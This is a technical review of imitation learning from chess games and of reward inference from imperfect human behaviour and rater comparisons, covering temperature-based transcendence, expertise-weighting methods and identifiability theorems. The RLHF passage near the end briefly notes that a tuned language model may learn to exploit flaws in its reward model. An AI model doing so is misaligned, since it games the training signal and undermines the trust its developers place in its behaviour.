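Zhang and colleagues proved that a model with a low enough temperature plays better than its best demonstrator if, and only if, always playing the most popular move would beat that demonstrator too. They assume that all the demonstrators face the same range of positions and contribute equally in each, and that the model has unlimited data and can represent any set of probabilities.

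They give two situations that meet the condition. One is a single player who usually plays correctly but sometimes picks a move at random. Her errors are spread over all the moves, so the best move remains her most frequent choice, and a model trained on her games can play better than she does. The other is a group of specialists, each of whom plays perfectly in some positions and at random elsewhere. In any position, the specialist's move is the group's most frequent choice, because the other players' choices are spread over all the moves.

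### The rating caps

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three transformers, each with about 50 million parameters, on Lichess games from January to October 2023. One learned from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and the third from players up to 1500. The networks learned to continue the written record of a game one character at a time. They received no ratings and no representation of the board, and they lost a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. Each then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish whose Lichess ratings the researchers had estimated.

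At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, which put the first nearly 500 points above the strongest players in its data. The network capped at 1500 did not surpass the players it imitated, and at a temperature of 1 none of the networks did.

Zhang and colleagues examined 100 games by the 1000-capped network to see where the improvement came from.

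| Temperature | Average gain in winning chances per move (percentage points) | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 2.2 | 29.6% |

The gain was uneven, exceeding 5 points in some positions. This fits their account of weak play, in which a player makes reasonable moves until one serious blunder. If players blunder in different ways, the vote removes most of the blunders.

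The vote is rarely a literal one, because most positions are new and the network has to generalise from similar ones.

### Why the third network failed

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes extra random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes extra random errors. If so, averaging over players rated 1500 would not correct the mistakes they make because of things none of them understands.

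As evidence, they measured how varied the recorded moves were in about 3,000 common positions for each cap. Variety fell as the cap rose. This is weak support, because variety is not the same as independent error. Stronger players may agree more only because more of them find the best move. The measure also covers mostly openings and endgames, where positions recur.

Another possible explanation is that the network itself could not play much above 1500, since the two successful networks reached about the same level despite caps 300 points apart. Later matches by Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, make that explanation less likely. Badanin tested the released 1500-capped network and Chess-GPT, another network of the same size that reads games as text, against a newer model, with every side playing its most likely legal move. The capped network scored 11% and Chess-GPT 28%, a difference of about 200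 rating points. So size and text input alone did not hold the capped network back, though differences in training could have contributed as much as the cap.

The newer model, CHSM8, learned from over a billion games in which both players were rated at least 1800. It beat the 1500-capped network by a margin equivalent to 363 rating points. CHSM8 has four times as many parameters, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the data, but it shows that a network that chooses the most likely move can still lose to a model trained on stronger players' games.

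Training on stronger players doesn't guarantee a stronger model either. Badanin trained a version of CHSM8 further on the games of 14 leading players, one player at a time, and the resulting models stayed within 40 rating points of the version they started from. The theorem assumes that a learner can reproduce its teachers' probabilities exactly, but a network that plays without search can't reproduce moves that a grandmaster found by calculation.

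### Voting and specialisation outside chess

Zhang and colleagues also ran language models of various sizes on a reading-comprehension benchmark and found that lower temperatures improved the answers. They didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so the result doesn't show that a model surpassed its sources.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, made that comparison with artificial sources. They built a large collection of facts about fictional people and places, gave each source its own mixture of true and false beliefs, and trained GPT-2 on paragraphs the sources generated. With 100 sources who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. The false beliefs were scattered over many wrong answers, so the true answer was usually the most common even when only one source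 in five believed it. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single source.

They point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so one can't count on this. Performance can also improve, they argue, if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose 10 people know a fact and 90 share the same false belief. If all of them write about it equally often, the false version makes up 90% of the text. If those who know the fact write 20 times as often, the true version makes up 200 of every 290 statements, or 69%, and wins a majority vote. In simulations where each source knew 1% or 10% of the facts and wrote mainly about those, accuracy was nearly perfect with enough sources.

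Chess leaves less room for this, because a player who doesn't understand a position still has to move. She can only avoid such positions in advance, for instance by choosing different openings.

Abreu and colleagues also tested models on questions that no single source could answer, because they required combining facts known to different sources. A larger model got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. Combining facts in this way goes beyond removing the sources' errors. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, stress that their chess results are not evidence of new abstract reasoning.

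### Estimating who is good at what

*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) presents a method, ILEED, that tries to identify which demonstrators to trust, and in which situations, rather than counting everyone equally as a vote does. ILEED learns a single policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation) together with an expertise level for each demonstrator.

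ILEED describes a situation s by a short list of numbers, f(s), for the skills it calls for, and demonstrator i by a list w_i for how good he is at each skill. His expertise in that situation is

ρ = σ(f(s) · w_i),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model then assumes that he follows the ideal policy π with probability ρ and otherwise picks one of the n actions at random:

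P(a) = ρ · π(a) + (1 − ρ)/n.

Beliaev and colleagues give an example with three actions, which the ideal policy chooses 10%, 10% and 80% of the time in one situation. One demonstrator has the required skill and follows this policy. The other has an expertise of 0.14, so he chooses the third action 0.14 × 80% + 0.86/3 ≈ 40% of the time, and each of the others about 30%. Plain imitation averages the two demonstrators' choices and gets 20%, 20% and 60%, while ILEED can recover the ideal policy.

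It does so without any labels for expertise, using only the recorded actions and who performed each one. A computer adjusts the policy, the skills and the expertise levels together to make those actions as probable as possible. In the example, adding random choices to the first person's behaviour can produce the second person's, but adding them to the second's cannot produce the first's. The data therefore fit best if the first person is the expert. Without the identities, the data would show only the average of the two people's behaviour and give no basis for separating them.

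Even when the demonstrators' identities are known, the answer may not be unique. The expert's probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80% could come from a policy that always chooses the third action, with noise corresponding to an expertise of 0.7. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the method can rule out such alternatives under certain conditions, including that it has already identified the right skills and that situations overlap in the skills they require.

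### How much each demonstrator's choice counts

In effect, ILEED holds a weighted vote. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves and the ideal policy always plays one of them. Under the formula above, a demonstrator's choice counts in favour of a move by

ln(1 + 30ρ/(1 − ρ)).

A player with an expertise of 0.9 has a vote with a weight of 5.6, and a player with an expertise of 0.3 has one with a weight of 2.6. So the stronger player outvotes two weaker players who agree, but not three.

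Weighting can thus correct a mistake that most people make, if better players avoid it. But ILEED assumes that errors are random, which adds to the weight of weak players' votes. Two people choosing at random would rarely pick the same one of 30 moves, so ILEED treats their agreement as good evidence for the move, even when it is worthless because both fell into the same trap.

### The chess test

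Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on endgames with only kings and pawns, taken from about ten million Lichess games played in 2019 by people rated 1000 to 2000. They split the players into five groups by rating and treated each group as one demonstrator. The method received the group labels but not their order by rating. It used one expertise level per group, because letting expertise vary with the situation had not improved the results.

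The estimated levels, from the weakest group to the strongest, were 0.921, 0.927, 0.930, 0.933 and 0.933. This is the correct order, although the last two are almost equal.

They then scored the moves of the learned policies with Stockfish, counting a forced checkmate against the player as −100 pawns.

| Policy | Average loss per move (pawns) |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 12.30 |
| Plain imitation | 4.00 |
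| ILEED | 3.27 |

By Beliaev and colleagues' rough interpretation, ILEED allows a forced checkmate on about 3% of its moves, compared with about 4% for plain imitation. Both play badly, and the networks were tiny and had no built-in rules of chess. There is also no figure for the human players, so the test doesn't show that ILEED surpassed the players it imitated.

Nor does the improvement owe much to trusting the better groups. The average expertise was 0.929, so ILEED treated about 7% of all moves as random. If plain imitation learned the average behaviour, and the researchers sampled moves from both policies, removing the random part alone should lower the loss to

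(4.00 − 0.071 × 12.30)/0.929 = 3.36.

That accounts for most of the gain. In this experiment, ILEED seems to have worked mainly as low temperature does, by removing scattered errors.

### What the identities add

A simulation by Beliaev and colleagues gives better evidence for the weighting. It used a grid world with three small tasks in sequence and three artificial demonstrators, each expert at one task and acting almost at random in the others. The table shows the average reward, out of a maximum of about 1.

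| Policy | Reward |
|---|---|
| Best demonstrator | 0.44 |
| Plain imitation | 0.10 |
| ILEED without identities | 0.10 |
| ILEED with one expertise level per demonstrator | 0.19 |
| Full ILEED | 0.70 |

Here, the learned policy clearly beats every demonstrator, and it needs both their identities and the situations to do so. But when all three demonstrators were good at everything, the policy scored 0.89, while the best demonstrator scored 0.94.

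The simulated errors were random, as the model assumes. The gain was smaller with demonstrations from six real people, who steered a robot arm to place a nut on a rod. Across seven combinations of operators, ILEED averaged a success rate of 66%, compared with 62% for a strong version of plain imitation. On the data from all six, the two methods tied at 78%.

### When the errors have a pattern

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, tested ILEED with errors that were not random. They simulated six demonstrators who mixed the actions of a fully trained robot controller with those of an early, weak version of it. The share of actions from the fully trained controller ranged from 10% to 90%, so the demonstrators made the same kinds of mistakes at different rates. The table gives the average rewards, including those for LEOS-IL, Pan and colleagues' method.

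| Simulated robot | Plain imitation | ILEED | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,342 | 1,428 | 6,085 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,318 | 1,526 | 8,751 |
| Swimmer | 21 | 17 | 305 |
| Walker2d | 308 | 440 | 3,959 |

ILEED had no consistent advantage over plain imitation. LEOS-IL did far better, partly because, unlike the other two, it also trains in the simulator.

LEOS-IL uses identities differently, by training a network to predict which demonstrator produced each action. Since the demonstrators differ only in how they mix good and bad actions, these predictions can be used to sort the actions into two kinds. But one can't tell from the data which kind is good, because the worst demonstrator would look like the best if the labels were reversed. Pan and colleagues therefore had an expert check a few actions, and found that one check worked about as well as five.

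So it is possible to remove a mistake that everyone sometimes makes, if people make it at different rates and someone can say which behaviour is better. Knowing who made the mistake doesn't help if everyone makes it equally often.

Beliaev and Pedarsani, who both worked on ILEED, later gave each demonstrator a personal bias as well as a level of randomness. In their *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024), person i acts on the values θ + e_i, where θ is the true values and e_i is the person's bias. This can separate one person's bias from another's, but not a bias they share, because only the sum affects behaviour. Suppose a knight is worth 3 pawns and three players value it at 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6. Their moves fit a true value of 3.5 with biases of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 just as well as a true value of 3 with biases of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Beliaev and Pedarsani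 prove that the true values give the best possible fit, but note that other values can fit just as well.

### Do chess players make the same mistakes?

Some chess errors are specific to the player, because McIlroy-Young and colleagues could identify players almost perfectly from their mistakes alone. The success of the 1000-capped network also suggests that many of the errors weak players make cancel out.

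Other errors are common to players of the same strength. Jiao and colleagues selected positions in which Maia-2's most likely move for the weakest players is a blunder. Suppose that in one such position 45% of weak players make the same blunder, 35% find the best move, and the rest play something else. A model that imitates these players plays the best move about a third of the time when it samples at temperature 1, but almost never at a low enough temperature. The positions were chosen using Maia-2's predictions, not counts of what people played, but Regan's later model, which was fitted to human games, also gives an inferior move the highest probability in some positions.

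The shared errors often have a recognisable cause. In 93.6% of their positions, Jiao and colleagues found at least one simple feature of the board, such as a threatened piece, that Maia-2 handles at high ratings but not at low ones. Giving more weight to stronger players would help with these errors, if the data include any such players, but not in the few endgames where stronger players blunder more often.

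None of these results directly measures how independent the errors are. Anderson and colleagues' most common endgames could be used to measure this, since each has hundreds of recorded blunders. One could take pairs of players who erred in the same position and count how often they chose the same losing or drawing move.

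## Inferring what a player wants from moves that contain errors

A system can imitate chess players without modeling their goal of winning, but reward inference has to separate the moves that show what players want from their mistakes. A mistake that most players make can easily be taken for something they want.

### A mistake that looks like a wish

Suppose players can take a pawn or leave it, and 70 per cent take it, even though this loses their queen four moves later. A queen is usually counted as worth nine pawns, so they end up eight pawns worse off.

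A researcher who doesn't know the goal of chess could fit a softmax choice model to these choices, with u as the unknown value of each option's true outcome. The fit gives

b · (u(queen lost) − u(queen kept)) = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

Since b is positive, the model assigns these players a preference for losing the queen. A larger b only weakens that preference, from 0.85 at b = 1 to 0.17 at b = 5. Recording more games from this position would make the estimate more precise but still wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a reward fitted under the wrong model of behaviour is still well defined but may not be the person's own.

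Now suppose the players want to win but look only two moves ahead. They see that they gain a pawn but miss that they then lose the queen. If b is 0.85 per pawn, they take the pawn with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.85)) = 70%, so this explanation fits the data equally well.

A different position, such as one where taking the pawn immediately loses the queen, can distinguish between the two explanations. The table shows how often each kind of player would take the pawn.

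| Player | Queen falls four moves later | Queen falls immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to lose the queen and sees everything | 70% | 70% |
| Wants to win and looks two moves ahead | 70% | 0.1% |

Real players rarely give up a queen for a pawn when the reply is obvious, so the second explanation is clearly better. But a softmax model over true outcomes can't represent that explanation, because the outcome is the same in both positions. If the positions are equally common, short-sighted players take the pawn 35% of the time overall, and the fit gives ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62. The sign is now right, but the preference for keeping the queen is less than a tenth as strong as it should be (−6.8). The inferred goal therefore depends on how many distant traps the data contain.

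The two-move player is only an illustration. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that cutting off an engine's search is a poor model of how people err.

### Errors that a softmax model can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which departures from softmax behaviour are harmless. If the researcher only needs to know which actions are best for the person, inference with a softmax model succeeds if and only if the person's most likely action in every situation is the best one. The errors can otherwise follow any pattern.

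The lost-queen example violates this condition, and so do the positions in which Regan's newer model makes an inferior move the most likely.

Even where the condition holds, the inferred values can be too distorted to guide decisions that involve risk. Regan and Haworth's model gives a player rated 1600 probabilities of 60.1%, 32.0% and 7.8% for three moves with scaled losses of 0, 0.1 and 0.5. A softmax fit with b = 1 turns these into costs of

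- ln(60.1/32.0) = 0.63 for the small loss
- ln(60.1/7.8) = 2.04 for the large loss.

The large loss is five times the small one, but the fit makes it only 3.2 times as bad. Suppose an assistant must choose between a certain small loss and a 25% chance of the large one. The certain loss is better, because its expected loss is 0.1 and the gamble's is 0.125. With the inferred losses, the assistant would take the gamble, because its expected loss would be 0.51 and the certain loss would be 0.63.

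Skalse and Abate proved that if the inferred reward must rank all possible policies correctly, the softmax model can be wrong only in its value of b. That error is harmless because it only rescales the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes.

A wrong assumption about patience can do much more damage. Many models multiply a reward by a discount factor, such as 0.99, for every step of delay. Skalse and Abate showed that even a tiny error in this factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For someone with a factor of 0.99, a gain of 1,000 points now and a loss of 1,010 points one step later cancel out, so we can't tell from her behaviour whether her goal includes such a pair. With a factor of 0.98, the same pair is worth about 10 points, and larger pairs are worth more.

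### Why behaviour alone doesn't reveal the goal

A researcher cannot avoid these problems by inferring the goal and the errors together unless they make further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and blind spots. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour if p(R) is the policy she follows.

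They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. The table applies their constructions to a chess player, and every row predicts the same moves in every position.

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To win | Searches for good moves, with human errors |
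| Nothing | Produces her usual moves whatever the goal |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Picks the move with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly the moves she makes | Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward |
| To lose | Plans as in the first row, but for the opposite of what she wants |

More data can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The second position in the lost-queen example was useful only because the example included just two kinds of player. A planner that tries to lose the queen when the trap is distant and to keep it when the trap is obvious would fit both positions.

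An assistant could serve the person very badly, because whatever it does, some goal consistent with the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest possible.

A player's beliefs also make it hard to infer what she wants from her moves. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much can be inferred about a person's or system's model of the world from behaviour. A player who takes the pawn may have searched far enough to see the trap but wrongly believed that her queen could escape.

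### Why simplicity doesn't help

When two explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward.

Running the planner on the reward generates the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The strange pairs in the second, third and fourth rows add only a few lines of code to the policy, which puts them among the simplest pairs that fit, in any programming language that can express those lines briefly. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule them out.

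Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the strange ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They don't prove this, but they reason that a sensible explanation has to specify the size of every bias, and that people disagree about what counts as irrational, so the explanation must contain information that isn't in the behaviour.

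This argument is less convincing for chess. The goal takes one line to write down, and a program that tries to win but makes human errors may be about as short as any program that reproduces people's moves. Even so, simplicity can't single out the right explanation if several programs are almost equally short. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that simplicity also can't separate the first row from the last, since reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length.

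### Assumptions that observation can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that reward inference needs what they call normative assumptions, assumptions about goals or planning that nobody can deduce from behaviour alone. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

An observer might assume that chess players want to win, or that a player who groans when she loses her queen has made a mistake. The groan is itself behaviour, so it counts as evidence of a mistake only if the observer already assumes something about what groans mean.

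Looking inside the decision process might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her strong hand loses only to one unlikely pair of cards, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice stays in the hand. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob probably has weaker cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign of strong cards. These opposite goals lead to the same choice. An observer who could read her reasoning would see whether she had estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the observer would need to know what the parts of her reasoning refer to, which is hard to work out for a human brain.

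### Learning people's biases from tasks with known goals

If researchers know what people want in some tasks, they can learn how those people plan and then use that knowledge to infer their goals in other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated demonstrators moving around small maps. Seven squares on each map carried rewards, some negative. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping off course. Each type was simulated with and without random noise in its choices.

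Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner. In one method, it learned from 7,000 maps with known rewards until its output matched the demonstrator's behaviour. They then held the network fixed and, on 1,000 other maps, adjusted their estimates of the unknown rewards until the network again reproduced what the demonstrator did.

Another method used no known rewards. It started with a network trained to imitate perfect planning, then adjusted that network and its estimate of the rewards together. It was compared with networks that were trained to assume perfect or softmax demonstrators and then kept fixed, and with an exact planning algorithm that assumed nearly perfect choices. The table shows the reward that perfect planning for the inferred goal would earn, as a percentage of the maximum.

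| Demonstrator | Network, assumes perfect | Network, assumes softmax | Network, learned from known goals | Network, learned without known goals | Exact planner, assumes nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Perfect, with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
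| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than either fixed assumption. But for all six demonstrators without noise, the exact planner did better than either learned planner, even though its assumption was wrong for five of them. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases was small compared with the performance lost by replacing exact planning with a neural network. The exact planner failed badly with some of the noisy demonstrators, so its advantage depends on a roughly correct assumption about the noise.

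A further test by Shah and colleagues illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. When they adjusted the planner and rewards together without starting from perfect planning, acting on the inferred goals earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Yet this version best predicted what a perfect demonstrator would do on maps with the same rewards but different walls, getting 72.4% of actions right. The exact planner got only 25.7% right, partly because several actions are often equally good, but acting on its inferred goals earned 98.1% of the maximum. A model that predicts people well may therefore have learned nothing useful about what they want.

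Chess has the known goal and the large amount of data this approach needs, but the result is hard to transfer to other tasks. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and accept that biases probably differ between dissimilar ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* adds that earlier methods for learning people's errors assume their behaviour doesn't change over time, which is false of an improving chess player.

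### How much harm a slightly wrong model does

No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters whether a small flaw in the model causes only a small error in the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a discouraging result and an encouraging one.

The discouraging result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how far to turn a wheel. For any model and any set of recorded actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose inferred goal is badly wrong. Hong and colleagues construct this person by making her differ from the model only in extremely narrow ranges around the recorded actions. This hardly changes her overall behaviour, but all the data come from those ranges. The researchers consider such a case unlikely in practice, since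 a person's biases would have to match the particular data that someone happened to record.

For the encouraging result, let θ be the numbers that describe the goal. Hong and colleagues measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a)/q(a)),

where p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a and q(a) is the model's prediction, both for the true goal. They average D over the situations the person meets. Under two assumptions, the expected squared error in θ is at most

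(2/c) · D.

Halving D therefore halves the limit on the squared error.

Even a researcher who knows exactly how a player thinks can't always infer what she wants from her moves. In the lost-queen position, a player who doesn't see that she will lose her queen makes the same move however much she values it, so the move contains no information about the queen's value to her.

The other assumption is strong log-concavity. As one of the numbers in θ rises, the logarithm of an action's probability must follow a curve that bends downwards everywhere, by at least an amount set by c. Once the action starts to become less likely, it can't become more likely again. For example, the more someone values chocolate, the more often she should choose it over vanilla.

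Hong and colleagues give a simple exception. On a small map, going up leads to a reward of either θ or 10 − θ, and another direction has a fixed value between the two extremes. Going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so as θ increases, the probability of going up falls and then rises again.

The limit also depends on c. Suppose θ is the log-odds of choosing one of two options in a softmax model. The limit is 19 times D if θ can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, but about 2,200 times D if θ can lie between −7 and 7, which is too loose to be useful except in rare cases. The limit grows because the model is nearly certain at the extremes, so choices there reveal little about the exact strength of a preference.

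In experiments by Hong and colleagues, inferred goals became steadily more accurate as the model of the person's behaviour improved. The researchers simulated people who were short-sighted, still learning, or wrong about how their actions worked. They also recorded ten people landing a simulated spacecraft, many of whom failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. The goal to be inferred was the pad's position, and the estimate improved as the researchers moved their model from near-perfect play towards an imitation of these ten people. But the goal was a single number, and the researchers needed recordings of people whose goal they already knew to build the imitation.

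Skalse and Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion, that no continuous model of behaviour is robust to small changes in what the person does. The results differ mainly because the two groups measure error differently. Suppose someone is almost indifferent between two options and chooses one 50.25% of the time. If that share drops to 49.75%, the inferred preference changes from +0.01 to −0.01. Hong and colleagues would count this as a tiny error, while Skalse and Abate would count it as the largest possible one because the inferred goal has reversed. Skalse and Abate's proof relies on cases like this, and they acknowledge that people with such weak preferences may be rare.

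### Players with a hidden search budget

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, replace random noise with limited thinking. They assume that a person searches for a good action but stops after a certain amount of computation, the budget, which the researcher can't observe. The probability of an action is

P(a) = Σ P(k) · P(a | budget k),

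where the sum runs over all possible budgets k.

Suppose a search of two moves leads players to take the poisoned pawn 90% of the time, and a deeper search leads them to take it 1% of the time. If s is the share of shallow searches, then

0.9 · s + 0.01 · (1 − s) = 0.7,

so s is 78%. The model explains the popular mistake without giving anyone a wish to lose the queen. It also predicts that few players will take the pawn when the queen falls immediately, because even the shallow search reveals the loss.

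Jacob and colleagues estimate a separate distribution of budgets for each group of players, choosing the distribution that makes the recorded actions most probable. If the goal is unknown, they estimate it at the same time. Running a separate search for every budget would be slow, so they use methods that improve their answer step by step. One long search then also provides the answers for all the shorter ones.

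Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people searching for the best of five exits from a maze, with search depths from 1 to 20. It recovered the depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of new actions, compared with 20% for a softmax model. The softmax model's estimates of b hardly differed between shallow and deep searchers. The researchers suggest that the method's remaining prediction errors came from mistakes in the inferred values of the exits, so even in this simulation it didn't fully recover the goal.

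For chess, they trained a small network on about six million Lichess moves to predict human moves and score positions. They then added a tree search and estimated its budget from 50,000 further moves by players rated 800–1000, 1400–1600 and 2000–2200. The comparison model kept the search but varied how strongly it favoured moves the network rated as likely for a human. The table shows how often each model predicted the move played.

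| Players grouped by | Comparison model | Hidden budget |
|---|---|---|
| Own rating | 43.77% | 44.17% |
| Opponent's rating | 43.84% | 44.17% |
| Time control | 43.61% | 44.15% |

The network alone scored 42.06%, and a search that gave every player the same budget scored 43.64%. Hidden budgets improved accuracy by only about half a percentage point over that fixed budget. With 12,040 test moves, each figure has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the leads in the table could be due to chance.

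The budgets are more informative because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the length of the game, as expected if they measured how much people think.

These results don't show that the method can discover what chess players want. Jacob and colleagues first trained the network that scores positions, then kept it fixed while they estimated the budgets, so the goal was set in advance. They also didn't test a softmax choice model on chess.

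*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) infers goals and limited foresight together from recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. The method learns one reward function, several policies that look different distances ahead, and a rule for weighting the policies in each situation. The table shows how often three methods predicted a person's next action.

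| Task | Standard reward inference | Varying foresight | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 54.9% | 64.7% | 68.9% |
| Overtaking | 62.9% | 71.8% | 79.4% |

Varying the foresight greatly improved the predictions but changed the inferred goals much less. Plain imitation still predicted best. The rewards from the two inference methods correlated at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, not far below the correlations between repeated runs of the same method. This agreement doesn't prove that either method found what people wanted, because both could make the same mistake. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, warns of the opposite case, in which methods produce the same behaviour but give its reward and noise different meanings.

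The inferred rewards at least differed from a simple record of behaviour. In the crossing task, they were higher for stepping forward than for standing still in all ten types of situation that Kim and colleagues examined, although people more often stood still in six of them. This makes sense if people wanted to get across and waited for cars to pass. A reward for whatever people do, like the one in the third row of Armstrong and Mindermann's table above, would have been higher for standing still in those six.

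### What chess can test

In chess, researchers can check whether a model of human error recovers a goal they already know. They could treat the values of a win, a draw and a loss as unknown, fit several error models to recorded games, and see which values each model produces. Narayanan and colleagues use 1, 0.5 and 0, the standard scores. Since the scale and the zero point are arbitrary, a successful model should put a win above a loss and a draw about halfway between.

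The researchers couldn't use Stockfish's evaluations for this, because those are calculated on the assumption that both sides want to win. They would need separate forecasts of how often each move leads to a win, a draw or a loss. They should also include plenty of positions with mistakes that many players make, since a softmax model that predicts ordinary moves well might still fail on traps.

A harder test could use antichess, a variant on Lichess in which a player wins by losing all her pieces. Researchers could learn an error model from ordinary chess and use it to infer the goal from antichess games. If the inferred goal were to keep pieces, the method would have learned the usual goal of chess rather than a general way of separating goals from mistakes. Antichess makes captures compulsory, which changes how people plan, so a failure would be harder to interpret than a success.

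Neither test would show that the error model works outside games. Someone who overlooks a threat five moves away may make different mistakes when choosing a job or a medical treatment. Success in chess also cannot remove the need for normative assumptions. Researchers can tell whether the inferred goal is right only because the rules and the players define what counts as winning.

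## From players who err to raters who err

RLHF also infers what people want, but it uses raters' comparisons of answers instead of people's actions. Raters vary in accuracy and comparisons vary in difficulty, much as chess players vary in skill and positions in difficulty. In chess, an engine can score each move, which helps researchers tell a weak player from a hard position, but raters' judgments come with no such score.

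Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Engineers first train a language model to imitate answers written by people. They then collect comparisons, because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. They use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, because otherwise it may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model.

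### Rating answers like chess players

The reward model learns its scores through the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers a and b have scores r_a and r_b, the probability that a rater prefers a is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b))).

This is Elo's formula in different units. Since 10^(−d/400) equals exp(−d · ln(10)/400), one unit of reward corresponds to 400/ln(10), or about 174 rating points. Each comparison is like a game between two answers, with the rater deciding the result. An answer that leads by one unit wins 73% of the time, the same as a player who leads by 174 points.

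Only differences between scores matter, as with Elo ratings. The scores of all answers to one question could rise by 10 without changing any prediction, so each question is like a separate pool of players. A chess player earns a rating over many games, but most answers appear in few comparisons, so the network has to predict an answer's score from its text.

### A rationality parameter for each rater

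The formula treats all raters alike. To let them differ, researchers give each rater j a rationality parameter g_j:

P = σ(g_j · (r_a − r_b)),

where σ is the logistic function and g_j plays the part of b in the softmax choice model.

Suppose a rater prefers answer a 73% of the time. The table shows three explanations that fit equally well.

| Rationality (g) | Quality gap | Gap in Elo points | Chance of preferring a |
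|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 87 | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 174 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 347 | 73% |

More comparisons by the same rater can't settle which is right, because g and the gap appear only as a product, like b and u in the softmax formula. If a second rater prefers a in 88% of comparisons, the log-odds are twice as large, so her g must be twice the first rater's. But the two values of g could still be 1 and 2, or 0.5 and 1.

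An outside measure of quality removes the ambiguity. If the raters were comparing two chess moves and an engine measured the gap between them as one pawn, the first rater's g would be 1 per pawn and the second's would be 2 per pawn. Researchers could then use these values to estimate gaps between moves that no engine has scored, provided the raters judge those moves as well as the ones the engine scored.

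Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a substitute for the engine. They show users one answer from a stronger language model and one from a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ on average, a user with attentiveness η prefers it with probability

1/2 + η · (μ − 1/2).

A rater who picks at random has η = 0. The same ambiguity appears here, since μ = 0.6 with full attention (η = 1) and μ = 1 with η = 0.2 both give 60%. Cai and Li therefore estimate μ separately, using a few tens of comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts.

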